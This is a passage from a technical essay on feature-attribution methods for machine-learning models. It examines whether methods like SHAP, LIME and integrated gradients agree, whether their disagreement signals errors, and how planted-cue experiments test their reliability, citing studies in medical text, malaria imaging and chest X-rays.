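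In the hospital example, suppose integrated gradients ranks age first while SHAP ranks earlier admissions first. Both explain the predicted number of days and use the same three columns, so step 1 reveals no difference. In step 2, an analyst finds that integrated gradients compared the patient with one who has zeros in every column, including age, while SHAP compared the patient with the training data. When the analyst reruns integrated gradients from the average patient, it gives 0.3, −0.2 and 3, the same as SHAP, so the conflict came from the different comparisons.

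A disagreement between methods with different settings is informative as long as the analyst knows what caused it, so Sarpong and Commey go a little too far when they conclude that it "reflects the choices, not the model." If the gradient of a feature is zero but integrated gradients gives it a high score, the output has levelled off, so the feature matters even though small changes to it do nothing. Likewise, if age gets a large score against a baseline of zero and a small one against the average, it adds a lot to every prediction but does not set this patient apart. Schlegel and Hänsch cite research on climate models in which changing the baseline helped answer different scientific questions.

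Plain gradients have no baseline, so the analyst cannot match them to SHAP at step 2 of the procedure and has to decide which of the two quantities is relevant to the error.

### Is disagreement a defect?

Krishna and colleagues treat disagreement as a problem because someone who has to explain why a model rated a defendant as high risk may run a single method, trust the result, and never learn that another method would have given a different reason. The practitioners in their study mostly chose between methods by habit or intuition. Disagreement also makes abuse easier. Koenen and Wright warn that a person could make chosen features look more or less important just by changing the baseline.

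The opposing view is that there is no reason to expect attribution methods to agree. Sarpong and Commey observe that gradients and Kernel SHAP compute different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. On this view, the problem is that researchers report every score as "importance" without saying what it measures.

Both positions can be right, because they concern different things. The linear example shows that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. But an engineer investigating a misclassified boat usually has one question, and answers to other questions don't help. The most important issue is how much the methods still disagree when they have the same target, units and baseline. Krishna and colleagues' figures can't settle this, since most of their 15 pairs compare different quantities. Koenen and Wright's simulations suggest that little disagreement would remain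 for simple additive data. Neither study measures the remaining disagreement for text or images, where most of the errors in this field occur.

Researchers also dispute whether agreement is a sign of quality. Those studying language models had often treated a low correlation between attention weights and established attribution methods as evidence against attention. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, tested this reasoning by comparing two attention-based explanations with five newer attribution methods. On a transformer, none of the explanations correlated strongly with any other. By that standard every method would fail, including those meant to serve as the reference. Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention-based explanations.

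Their argument applies more widely. Agreement with SHAP supports a new method only if SHAP is right about the case in question, and if we knew it was right, we would have less need for the new method. Methods with similar formulas, such as gradients and SmoothGrad, will also agree simply because of that similarity.

Deciding what should replace agreement is harder. Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match human intuition for the task. This is risky for error analysis, because an explanation can match intuition without being faithful to the model. Measuring faithfulness directly is the more obvious alternative, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compared faithfulness measures for tabular classifiers and found that they also conflict. Much of the reason is probably the same as for attribution methods. A test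 that removes the top features has to replace them with something, and the choice of replacement can determine the result, as it did with the flood images.

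## Do the methods agree less when the model is wrong?

The closest thing to a direct comparison suggests that attribution methods agree slightly more when the model is wrong. A study of medical texts claims to have found roughly the opposite, but it did not measure agreement on any wrong predictions. If methods usually agreed about correct predictions and disagreed about wrong ones, a program could run several methods on each new input and send the conflicting cases to a person, without knowing the true answer.

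### The medical-abstract study

Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, used a language model with about 400 million parameters to sort abstracts of medical papers into five categories, without training it on this task. They wrote five descriptions of each category, and the model estimated the probability that the abstract implied each description. The category with the highest average probability became the prediction.

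They tested the model on 1,000 abstracts from each category. They then explained some predictions with SHAP, LIME, occlusion, input-times-gradient and attention-times-gradient, which multiplies the attention a token receives by the derivative of the output with respect to that attention. For each of the ten pairs of methods, they calculated the Jaccard index of the top 20 tokens. Recall is the share of a category's abstracts that the model labelled correctly:

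| Category | Recall | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Neoplasms (tumours) | 85.7% | 0.335 |
| Cardiovascular | 84.2% | 0.282 |
| Digestive | 76.7% | 0.299 |
| Nervous system | 74.5% | 0.242 |
| General | 6.0% | 0.171 |

All five methods picked "metastatic" in the tumour abstract and "liver" in the digestive one, but no token was common to all five in the general one. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that the methods agree more when the model predicts better, and that agreement could indicate whether a prediction is reliable.

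However, the recall column is based on 1,000 abstracts per category, while the agreement column is based on a single abstract per category, which the researchers chose for its clear vocabulary. The model had classified all five of these abstracts correctly. The abstract from the general category, about jaw inflammation, was one of only 60 in that category that the model got right, so treating low agreement as a sign of error would have flagged a correct prediction.

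The study reports the general result as 0.171 ± 0.088, but the 0.088 is the spread across the ten pairs of methods. It doesn't measure how much agreement varies from one abstract to another, so agreement on a second tumour abstract might also have been 0.171.

The general abstract's low average also depends heavily on one method, occlusion. This abstract had the lowest agreement of the five abstracts for only four pairs of methods, and three of those pairs included occlusion. Without occlusion, its average is 0.21, the same as for the nervous-system abstract, although recall was 6% in the general category and 74.5% in the nervous-system category.

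The 6% is unusually low, since guessing would give 20%. The researchers described the general category as illness affecting the whole body, with symptoms such as fever or fatigue. In the dataset, the category also includes papers on sore throats, jaw pain and lung biopsies. Many of the errors may therefore come from a mismatch between the descriptions and the labels.

#### Five errors explained with SHAP

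In a separate audit, the researchers applied SHAP to five abstracts from the general category that they list as misclassified:

| Subject | Prediction | Leading tokens | Failure pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney scarring | Cardiovascular | "hemodynamic", "atherosclerosis", "glomerular" | Semantic overlap |
| Cells turning malignant after HPV-18 infection | Neoplasms | "malignancy", "tumor", "carcinoma" | Lexical hypersensitivity |
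| Bleeding in kidney failure | Cardiovascular | "pressure", "blood" | Semantic overlap |
| Streptococcal throat infection | Neoplasms | "it", "diagnose" | Loss of attribution coherence |
| Safety of outpatient lung biopsy | Neoplasms | "biopsy" | Lexical hypersensitivity |

Semantic overlap occurs when the model assigns a general abstract to a specific speciality because they share terms. Lexical hypersensitivity occurs when one or a few words dominate the prediction. Attribution loses coherence when the highest scores fall on words with no clear medical meaning.

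Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues list the HPV abstract as an error in both of their tables, but write in the discussion that the model "identifies the correct label". The dataset's label may be doubtful, which would reconcile the two statements. A paper about cells becoming malignant can reasonably be classed as a paper about tumours, and words like "carcinoma" are good evidence for that. The biopsy case is debatable too, because doctors often take lung biopsies when they suspect cancer.

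The researchers connect the scattered scores in the throat-infection case with the low Jaccard index for the general category. But they used only SHAP in the audit, so it can't show whether the methods disagreed. The other four methods might also have given "it" a high score.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

Two methods that picked their top tokens at random would still share a few. If a text has $n$ tokens, each token in the first list has a probability of $20/n$ of appearing in the second. The expected number of shared tokens is therefore

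$$20 \times \frac{20}{n} = \frac{400}{n}$$

and the Jaccard index follows from that number:

| Tokens in the text | Shared by chance | Approximate Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 5.7 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.05 |

An index of 0.171 corresponds to about six shared tokens, and 0.335 to about ten. Agreement on the general abstract is therefore three times chance if the text has 200 tokens, but not far above chance if it has 100. The study does not report the lengths of the five abstracts.

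Random picks from the whole text are also a low baseline. Two methods that both ignored words like "the" and "of" would overlap more, even if they chose at random from the remaining words. If 60 words remained, the methods would share 6.7 on average and have an index of 0.20, which is higher than the result for the general abstract.

The lists also seem to have had different lengths. Two lists of 20 distinct tokens have an index of 0.026 if they share one token and 0.053 if they share two. The study reports 0.036 for LIME and occlusion on the general abstract. That matches 1/28, or one shared token in two lists with a total of 29 entries instead of 40, perhaps because the program merged repeated words. Shorter lists share fewer tokens by chance, and with 15 tokens each, the expected number falls to $225/n$.

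A simple correction, similar to the one used for agreement between human annotators, is

$$J_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{J - J_{\text{chance}}}{1 - J_{\text{chance}}}$$

The score is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical lists. With 20 tokens per list and 200 tokens per text, the tumour abstract scores 0.30 and the general one 0.12. If the general abstract has only 100 tokens, its score falls to 0.07. A fair comparison of two texts must therefore account for their lengths.

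### Predictions that are consistently wrong

No large study seems to have compared agreement on correct and incorrect predictions with the model's confidence held constant. The nearest is Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*. They trained text classifiers on four datasets and recorded whether the model labelled each text correctly after each of five passes through the training data. They then compared texts it had labelled correctly all five times, two or three times, and never. The attribution methods were DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and a SHAP-based variant of each. Agreement here is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two methods' scores:

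| Task | Always right | Sometimes right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentence | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sentiment of short film-review excerpts | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Type of question | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

On three of the four tasks, the methods agreed slightly more on consistently wrong predictions than on consistently right ones. On the fourth, they agreed about equally on both. Agreement was highest for texts on which the model kept changing its answer, so uncertainty did not reduce agreement either.

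This surprised Jukić and colleagues, who suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for one answer that small changes barely affect the output, which leaves gradient-based methods little to measure. Near the boundary between two answers, they reason, small changes affect the output a lot, so the methods can identify the decisive words more precisely. Consistent with this, they found that the derivatives tended to be smaller when the model was more confident (a correlation of −0.39).

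The pattern also depends on how the model was trained. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the model's internal representation of each word close to the word itself, agreement rose in every group. With this penalty, the methods agreed more on texts the model consistently got wrong than on texts it consistently got right in two tasks, and less in the other two.

These results may not extend to occlusion or to LIME, which the researchers left out because it was too slow. Some predictions counted as wrong may also be right, because the labels are wrong. *Dataset Cartography* (2020), which introduced this way of sorting examples, investigates mislabelled data among the examples that models rarely get right. When only the label is wrong, there is no reason to expect the explanation to look like that of an error.

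*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) provides some indirect support from image classifiers. It used mosaics of photographs to measure how precisely each method located the evidence for a class. Methods were more likely to do well or badly on the same images when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as breeds of mountain dog, than when they were easy to tell apart. This is another case where methods behaved more similarly on harder decisions, though it doesn't show that they highlighted the same pixels.

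### Why errors could go either way

There are still good reasons to expect less agreement on some errors. Models make more mistakes when their confidence is low, and in those cases many pieces of evidence may have similar strength. Suppose two methods' scores for the same word typically differ by 0.2. If one word scores 3 and the others less than 1, both methods will rank it first, but if ten words score between 0.9 and 1.1, their order will be almost arbitrary. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, points to other possible sources of disagreement, including interactions between features and regions with little data. Errors are probably common in such regions.

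Methods can also disagree because one explains the predicted class and another explains the true class. This source of disagreement appears only on errors, since the two classes are the same whenever the model is right.

Some methods have the opposite problem and hardly respond to the class being explained. *CASE* (2025) reports that Grad-CAM and similar methods often produce nearly identical maps for different classes on the same photograph. Two methods that always highlight the main object will agree whether the model is right or wrong.

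Raw scores and probabilities can also produce different rankings, especially for confident predictions. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues applied occlusion to the probability but gradient-based methods to the raw score. Suppose a two-class model gives a raw score of 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.982. One word adds 2 to the score and another subtracts 2, so their effects on the raw score are equal in size. Removing the first lowers the probability by 0.101, while removing the second raises it by only 0.016. Occlusion would therefore rank the first word above the second by absolute size. If the raw score were 0, removing either word would change the probability by 0.381, and the two would tie.

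Attribution methods could agree very closely on confident errors caused by a single strong cue. If "biopsy" alone makes the model answer "neoplasms", most reasonable methods should give that word the highest score. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (White, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing classifiers instead of attribution methods. Six kinds of classifier mostly made the same predictions but relied on different features when no single feature dominated. An alarm based on disagreement between methods may therefore miss an error that depends on one spurious cue, because the methods would give a clear and consistent explanation for it.

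Some measures miss such agreement. Suppose two methods both rank "biopsy" first in a text of 200 tokens, and the other 19 tokens in each method's top 20 hardly matter and are effectively random. The lists then share $1 + 19^2/199 \approx 2.8$ tokens on average, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.08. This is barely above chance, although both methods attribute the error to the same word. Jukić and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a seven-word sentence in which two methods give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other words in opposite orders. Kendall's rank correlation is −0.43, while the Pearson correlation is 0.99.

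### Disagreement as an alarm

A pilot study of malaria appears to show that agreement can warn of errors. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, cut 2,847 small images out of 250 photographs of blood smears. A group of six networks classified them by parasite species or as containing no parasite. The researchers then counted how many of three methods (Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) "supported" each prediction:

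| Supporting methods | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | 73.8% |
| 1 | 612 | 81.0% |
| 2 | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| 3 | 712 | 89.5% |

A method "supported" a prediction if the top quarter of its map overlapped a box marking the parasite with an IoU of at least 0.5. The count therefore measures how well the maps match an annotation, not how well the methods agree with each other. A clinic would not have this annotation for a new patient unless somebody drew it. Since each map highlights exactly 25% of the image, a method can support a prediction only if the box covers between 12.5% and 50% of the image. The parasite's size within the image could explain some of the result.

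Which methods support a prediction may also matter more than how many do. When LIME and SHAP supported the prediction but Grad-CAM did not, accuracy was 78.8%, almost the same as for images with fewer than two supporting methods (78.9%). Bitew and colleagues found that the three methods' maps overlapped with an average IoU of 0.58, but they did not compare the overlap between correct and incorrect predictions.

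Even if the result is taken at face value, low agreement between methods is a weak sign of error. A laboratory that rechecked every image with fewer than two supporting methods would recheck 30% of the images and find about 182 of the 456 errors, or 40%. Rechecking a random 30% of the images would find about 30% of the errors.

The model's own confidence was more useful for telling correct predictions from errors. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.812, and adding the number of supporting methods raised it to 0.836, a real but small improvement. In this study, 1,708 of the images had also been used as training data, but the held-out images showed the same 7.3-point gap in accuracy between predictions with at least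 two supporting methods and the rest.

A much larger study found even less benefit from checking where the evidence lies. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at another American hospital and at two in Vietnam. For each of 303,768 decisions per network, they divided the share of the attribution that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered.

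Among findings that the networks reported as present, this ratio had AUROCs of 0.484 and 0.524 at the training hospital, compared with 0.646 and 0.660 for confidence. Adding it to a detector that already used confidence never improved the AUROC by more than about 0.01. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. This weakens the case for the similar error warning suggested by the lung scan results.

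For one network, the relationship between the ratio and errors reversed. At the training hospital, predictions with attribution more concentrated in the chest were slightly more likely to be wrong at a given level of confidence. In Vietnam, they were more likely to be right, so a detector tuned at the training hospital performed worse in Vietnam when it included the ratio. Chapagai and colleagues found plenty of disagreement between methods but did not test whether it could be used to flag errors.

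### A test that would settle the question

The medical-abstract study already has most of the data needed to answer this question. Its recall figures imply 1,729 errors among the 5,000 predictions. If agreement varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 63 errors and 63 correct predictions would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the two groups at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would require about 390 of each.

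Each error needs a comparable correct prediction. A wrong tumour prediction, for instance, should be matched with a correct tumour prediction that has similar confidence and a similar length of text. Without matching on confidence, the test might show only that methods behave differently when the model is unsure, and the confidence score already shows when that is. The errors should include borderline cases as well as confident ones, because leaving out borderline predictions, as Dhara and Sheth did, would bias the comparison.

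All methods should explain the same model output. A good choice is the raw score of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up, because it has the same definition for right and wrong predictions and doesn't require the true label. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) show why the explained class matters in a related test of whether explanations stay similar after small changes to an image. In some conditions, up to 99% of the changes altered the predicted class, so the explanation should have changed too. They therefore compare the original and changed images only when both have the same predicted class, but do not establish whether differences in confidence affect the result.

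The researchers would then correct each agreement score for chance, using that text's length and the actual lengths of the lists. They should run LIME and SHAP twice on every text, since two methods can hardly agree with each other more closely than each agrees with itself across runs. People who don't know the model's answer should recheck the labels of the supposed errors.

If a difference remained, it would be worth testing whether agreement and confidence together find more errors than confidence alone on data from a new source, with any thresholds fixed in advance. Researchers should report confident errors separately, because confidence scores already help to catch the uncertain ones.

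## When several methods agree, are they right?

Several attribution methods can highlight the same cue and all be wrong, because many of them are affected by the same irrelevant properties of an input. Researchers have shown this with models whose cues they knew in advance. On ordinary data, nobody knows for certain which cues a model uses, so there is nothing to check an attribution against. Faithfulness measures don't solve this, since *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* found that they also conflict with one another.

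### Building a model with a known answer

In a planted-fault experiment, researchers build a known fault into the data or the model and check whether a method reveals it. Some researchers plant wrong labels or damage the model's weights, but planting a cue tests most directly whether an attribution is right.

A model may ignore a cue that researchers insert into its training data. If a researcher pastes a watermark onto every dog in a set of cat and dog photographs, the model can still learn to recognise the dogs themselves. A map that highlights the dog would then be right, but the researcher would count it as wrong. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this flaw in an earlier experiment that had matched backgrounds to labels in photographs of dogs and birds. A model trained on those photographs did well when given only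 the animal, only the background, or both.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by first changing labels at random. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so no model can expect an accuracy above $\max(r, 1-r)$ from the original content. At $r = 0.5$, the labels are completely random. They then add a cue to each photograph according to its new label. A model that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the cue, since guessing would almost never get 95% of 200 test photographs right.

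The model can also use the cue's absence. If only one class has a watermark, an empty corner is evidence for the other class. Zhou and colleagues therefore count attribution as correct anywhere that the cue could have appeared. If $R$ is that region, they measure

$$\text{Attr\%} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

which should be close to 1 for a model that depends only on the cue.

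They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five planted cues: blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. Seventy networks exceeded 95% accuracy. On these networks, none of the five methods tested (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently placed nearly all of its attribution in the regions containing the cue. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. Random scores would have placed 40% there.

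The methods were better at highlighting a watermark than at showing that its absence had led to the other answer. SHAP also found larger watermarks more easily than smaller ones, but engineers mostly need help with cues they would overlook.

Attention weights did worse in a similar test on text. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks learned this rule and were more than 97% accurate. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

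### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in text without scrambling the original task. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of real texts, inserted special tokens into the copies, and set the labels according to those tokens. They used three rules:

- a single token determines the label;
- a token determines the label only if a certain other token is also present;
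- the order of two tokens determines the label.

The researchers checked that each model had learned the rule by testing it on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Models trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The researchers then measured each method's precision, which is the share of its k top-ranked tokens that were planted, where k is the number of planted tokens.

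They used two kinds of model, BERT (a transformer) and an LSTM. These are some of the results for short sentences from film reviews:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length of each token's gradient vector) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
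| Input-times-gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients (zero baseline) | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

On BERT, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients had the same precision to two decimal places for every combination of dataset and rule. They almost certainly picked the same tokens, and those tokens were usually wrong. Even when a single token determined the label, both methods ranked some other token first in 71% of the sentences. This may be because BERT rescales its token vectors to a standard size early on, so shrinking a vector towards zero hardly changes the input to the rest of the network.

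An engineer who ran the three gradient-based methods on BERT and took a majority vote would therefore have rejected the best one. Always trusting plain gradients wouldn't fix this, because on the LSTM they found only about half of the planted tokens when the rule involved two tokens. Small settings also changed the results. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline raised the precision of integrated gradients from 0.29 to 0.71 in the one-token test, and averaging the components of the gradient vector instead of taking its length reduced the gradient method's precision from 0.99 to about 0.4.

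Both models are far smaller than current language models, so the ranking of methods may be out of date.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

An engineer also needs to know whether a method would highlight a cue in a model that ignores it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying dog breeds. In each task, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class, such as children before puberty in the hand X-rays.

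They verified each model with a "spurious score". This takes images that lack the cue $c$ and that the model does not assign to the marked class $j$, adds the cue, and measures how often the answer changes to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score comes from an intervention test, so it does not depend on any attribution method. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

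They then compared attribution maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used four comparisons:

| Measure | Maps compared | Desirable result |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | The spurious model's map of an image with the cue, and an ideal map that highlights only the cue | High |
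| Unknown cue | The spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the cue | Low |
| False alarm | The spurious and normal models' maps of an image with the cue | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal map | The normal model's map of an image with the cue, and the ideal map | Low |

The results for the hospital tag were:

| Task | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
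|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| | Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | False alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Known cue | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| | Unknown cue | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | False alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| | False alarm against the ideal map | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
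| Dog breeds | Known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| | Unknown cue | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| | False alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | False alarm against the ideal map | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, all four methods highlighted the tag both in models that used it (similarities of 0.65 to 0.81) and in models that ignored it (0.46 to 0.61). On the dog photographs, the gradient map was slightly more similar to the ideal map when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when it used the tag (0.71). An engineer who ran all four methods on a normal model could have seen the tag in every map and wrongly concluded that the model depended on it.

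The index may exaggerate the problem because two maps also score higher when they are blank in the same places, and an ideal map that highlights only a small tag is mostly blank.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a tag may only look at images without one. On these images, guided backpropagation produced similar maps for spurious and normal models (0.64 to 0.75), so the engineer would have noticed nothing wrong. The other methods' maps differed more between the two kinds of model, but to use that difference, the engineer would need a normal model for comparison and would need to know how much two normal models' maps differ. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method reliably revealed a cue the user did not already suspect.

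Stripes gave similar results to the tag. Blur was harder to detect even when known, and similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. This result is less certain because the paper's appendix also lists values of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays, and doesn't explain the difference.

#### The study with 200 people

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues and did not warn the other. Participants saw only the model's predictions or one of three kinds of explanation:

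- SmoothGrad maps;
- TCAV, which measures how strongly a class's score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images;
- the training examples that most influenced the prediction.

The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
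| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made people more cautious about the spurious model, lowering the median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and people should reject a faulty model. Only people who got the warning and saw TCAV gave a median rating below 3. TCAV probably helped them because someone had already defined the spurious cue as a concept to test.

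### Bright shapes and sharp edges

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why different methods might highlight the same irrelevant feature. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 9,600 photographs, in three versions of the data. In the "confounded" version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the "balanced" version, it appeared on half of each and did not help predict the label. The third version had no watermarks.

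The confounded networks did rely on the watermark. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones. The balanced networks had an AUROC of 0.89 on both sets of images.

The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. For each map, Clark and colleagues divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average score over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't, whichever data the network had learned from. Across the confounded and balanced networks, they calculated how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained:

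| Method | Whether the test image had a watermark | Whether the watermark was useful in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, epsilon rule | 70% | 3% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, alpha-beta rule | 67% | 3% |

All five methods therefore marked the watermark as important, even when it was useless for the task. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all.

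To find out whether brightness or edges mattered more, the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, without changing how the pictures looked. Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule now gave the watermark's area lower scores when the watermark was present, while deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave it higher scores. The encoding can matter because methods such as integrated gradients favour pixels with large values when the baseline is zero.

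A high score on a useless watermark can be faithful. A balanced network may use the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture underneath, and the scores would then correctly show that those pixels affect the output. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark favoured "dog" or had no consistent direction. But an engineer looking for a spurious cue needs to tell the confounded networks from the balanced ones, and these maps barely distinguish them. The study used one type of network and did not include LIME or occlusion.

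The finding also affects how to read planted-cue experiments, because a method may highlight a hospital tag for its brightness and sharp edges and so appear to have detected the model's dependence on it. The poor results for blur, which removes edges, fit this explanation.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a method highlights a tag in 90% of the models that use it and in 60% of those that don't, and an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model uses the tag. If one map highlights the tag, the probability rises to

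$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 27\%$$

If four methods with these rates made their mistakes independently and all highlighted the tag, the probability would rise to 56%. But if all four highlight the tag because it is bright, the last three maps add no evidence and the probability stays at 27%. Real methods fall between these cases, and those with related formulas are probably closer to the second.

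Agreement can also come from the way developers trained the model. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, made it part of the training objective:

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \lambda D$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $D$ measures the disagreement between gradients and integrated gradients, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on that disagreement. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods that were not in the objective, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On an electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

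The explanations remained meaningful. When the researchers added columns of random numbers to the electricity data, LIME ranked one among its top five features for 9.1% of the inputs, compared with 11.8% for an ordinary network. The new networks were also closer to linear, but making networks more linear by penalizing large weights did not improve agreement.

Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that such agreement is a useful sanity check because the choice of method then matters less. This is true, but the training objective does not discourage the model from using spurious cues. A boat classifier trained this way could still depend on asphalt, and all the methods might agree that it does. Training this way also produces a different model, whose explanations may not apply to the old model's errors.

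#### The case for combining methods

Schwarzschild and colleagues cite earlier work that combines several methods' scores into one, which can make explanations more stable. A simple model shows why this helps and where it stops helping. Suppose each method's score is the true contribution plus an error $b$ that all the methods share and an independent error $e$ of its own. The average of $k$ methods then has an error variance of

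$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

If the shared error and each method's own error both have a standard deviation of 1, a single method has a typical error of 1.41 and an average of four has 1.12. Adding more methods can't bring it below 1, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error. Combining methods therefore reduces sampling noise, such as LIME's, but not a bias toward bright shapes that all the methods share. The average is also meaningful only if the scores measure the same quantity.

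Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" instead. Before explaining the real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known cue and check whether their method highlights it. Adebayo and colleagues' results suggest also training a model that ignores the cue, to see how often the method wrongly highlights it. Both test models should resemble the real one, since a method that works on an LSTM may fail on BERT.

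### Impossibility results

For some methods, even perfect agreement can reveal nothing about how the model behaves near an input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

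For a model of this kind, the two properties determine every score:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

where $X_j$ comes from the baseline. All complete and linear methods give this same number. It depends on the function's value at the input and at the baseline, and ignores how the function behaves around the input.

Suppose road covers 0.6 of a photograph, the baseline has no road, and the "car" score of three models depends on the road as follows:

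| Model | Score with no road | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.6 | Attribution to road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1.33 | 1 | 1 |

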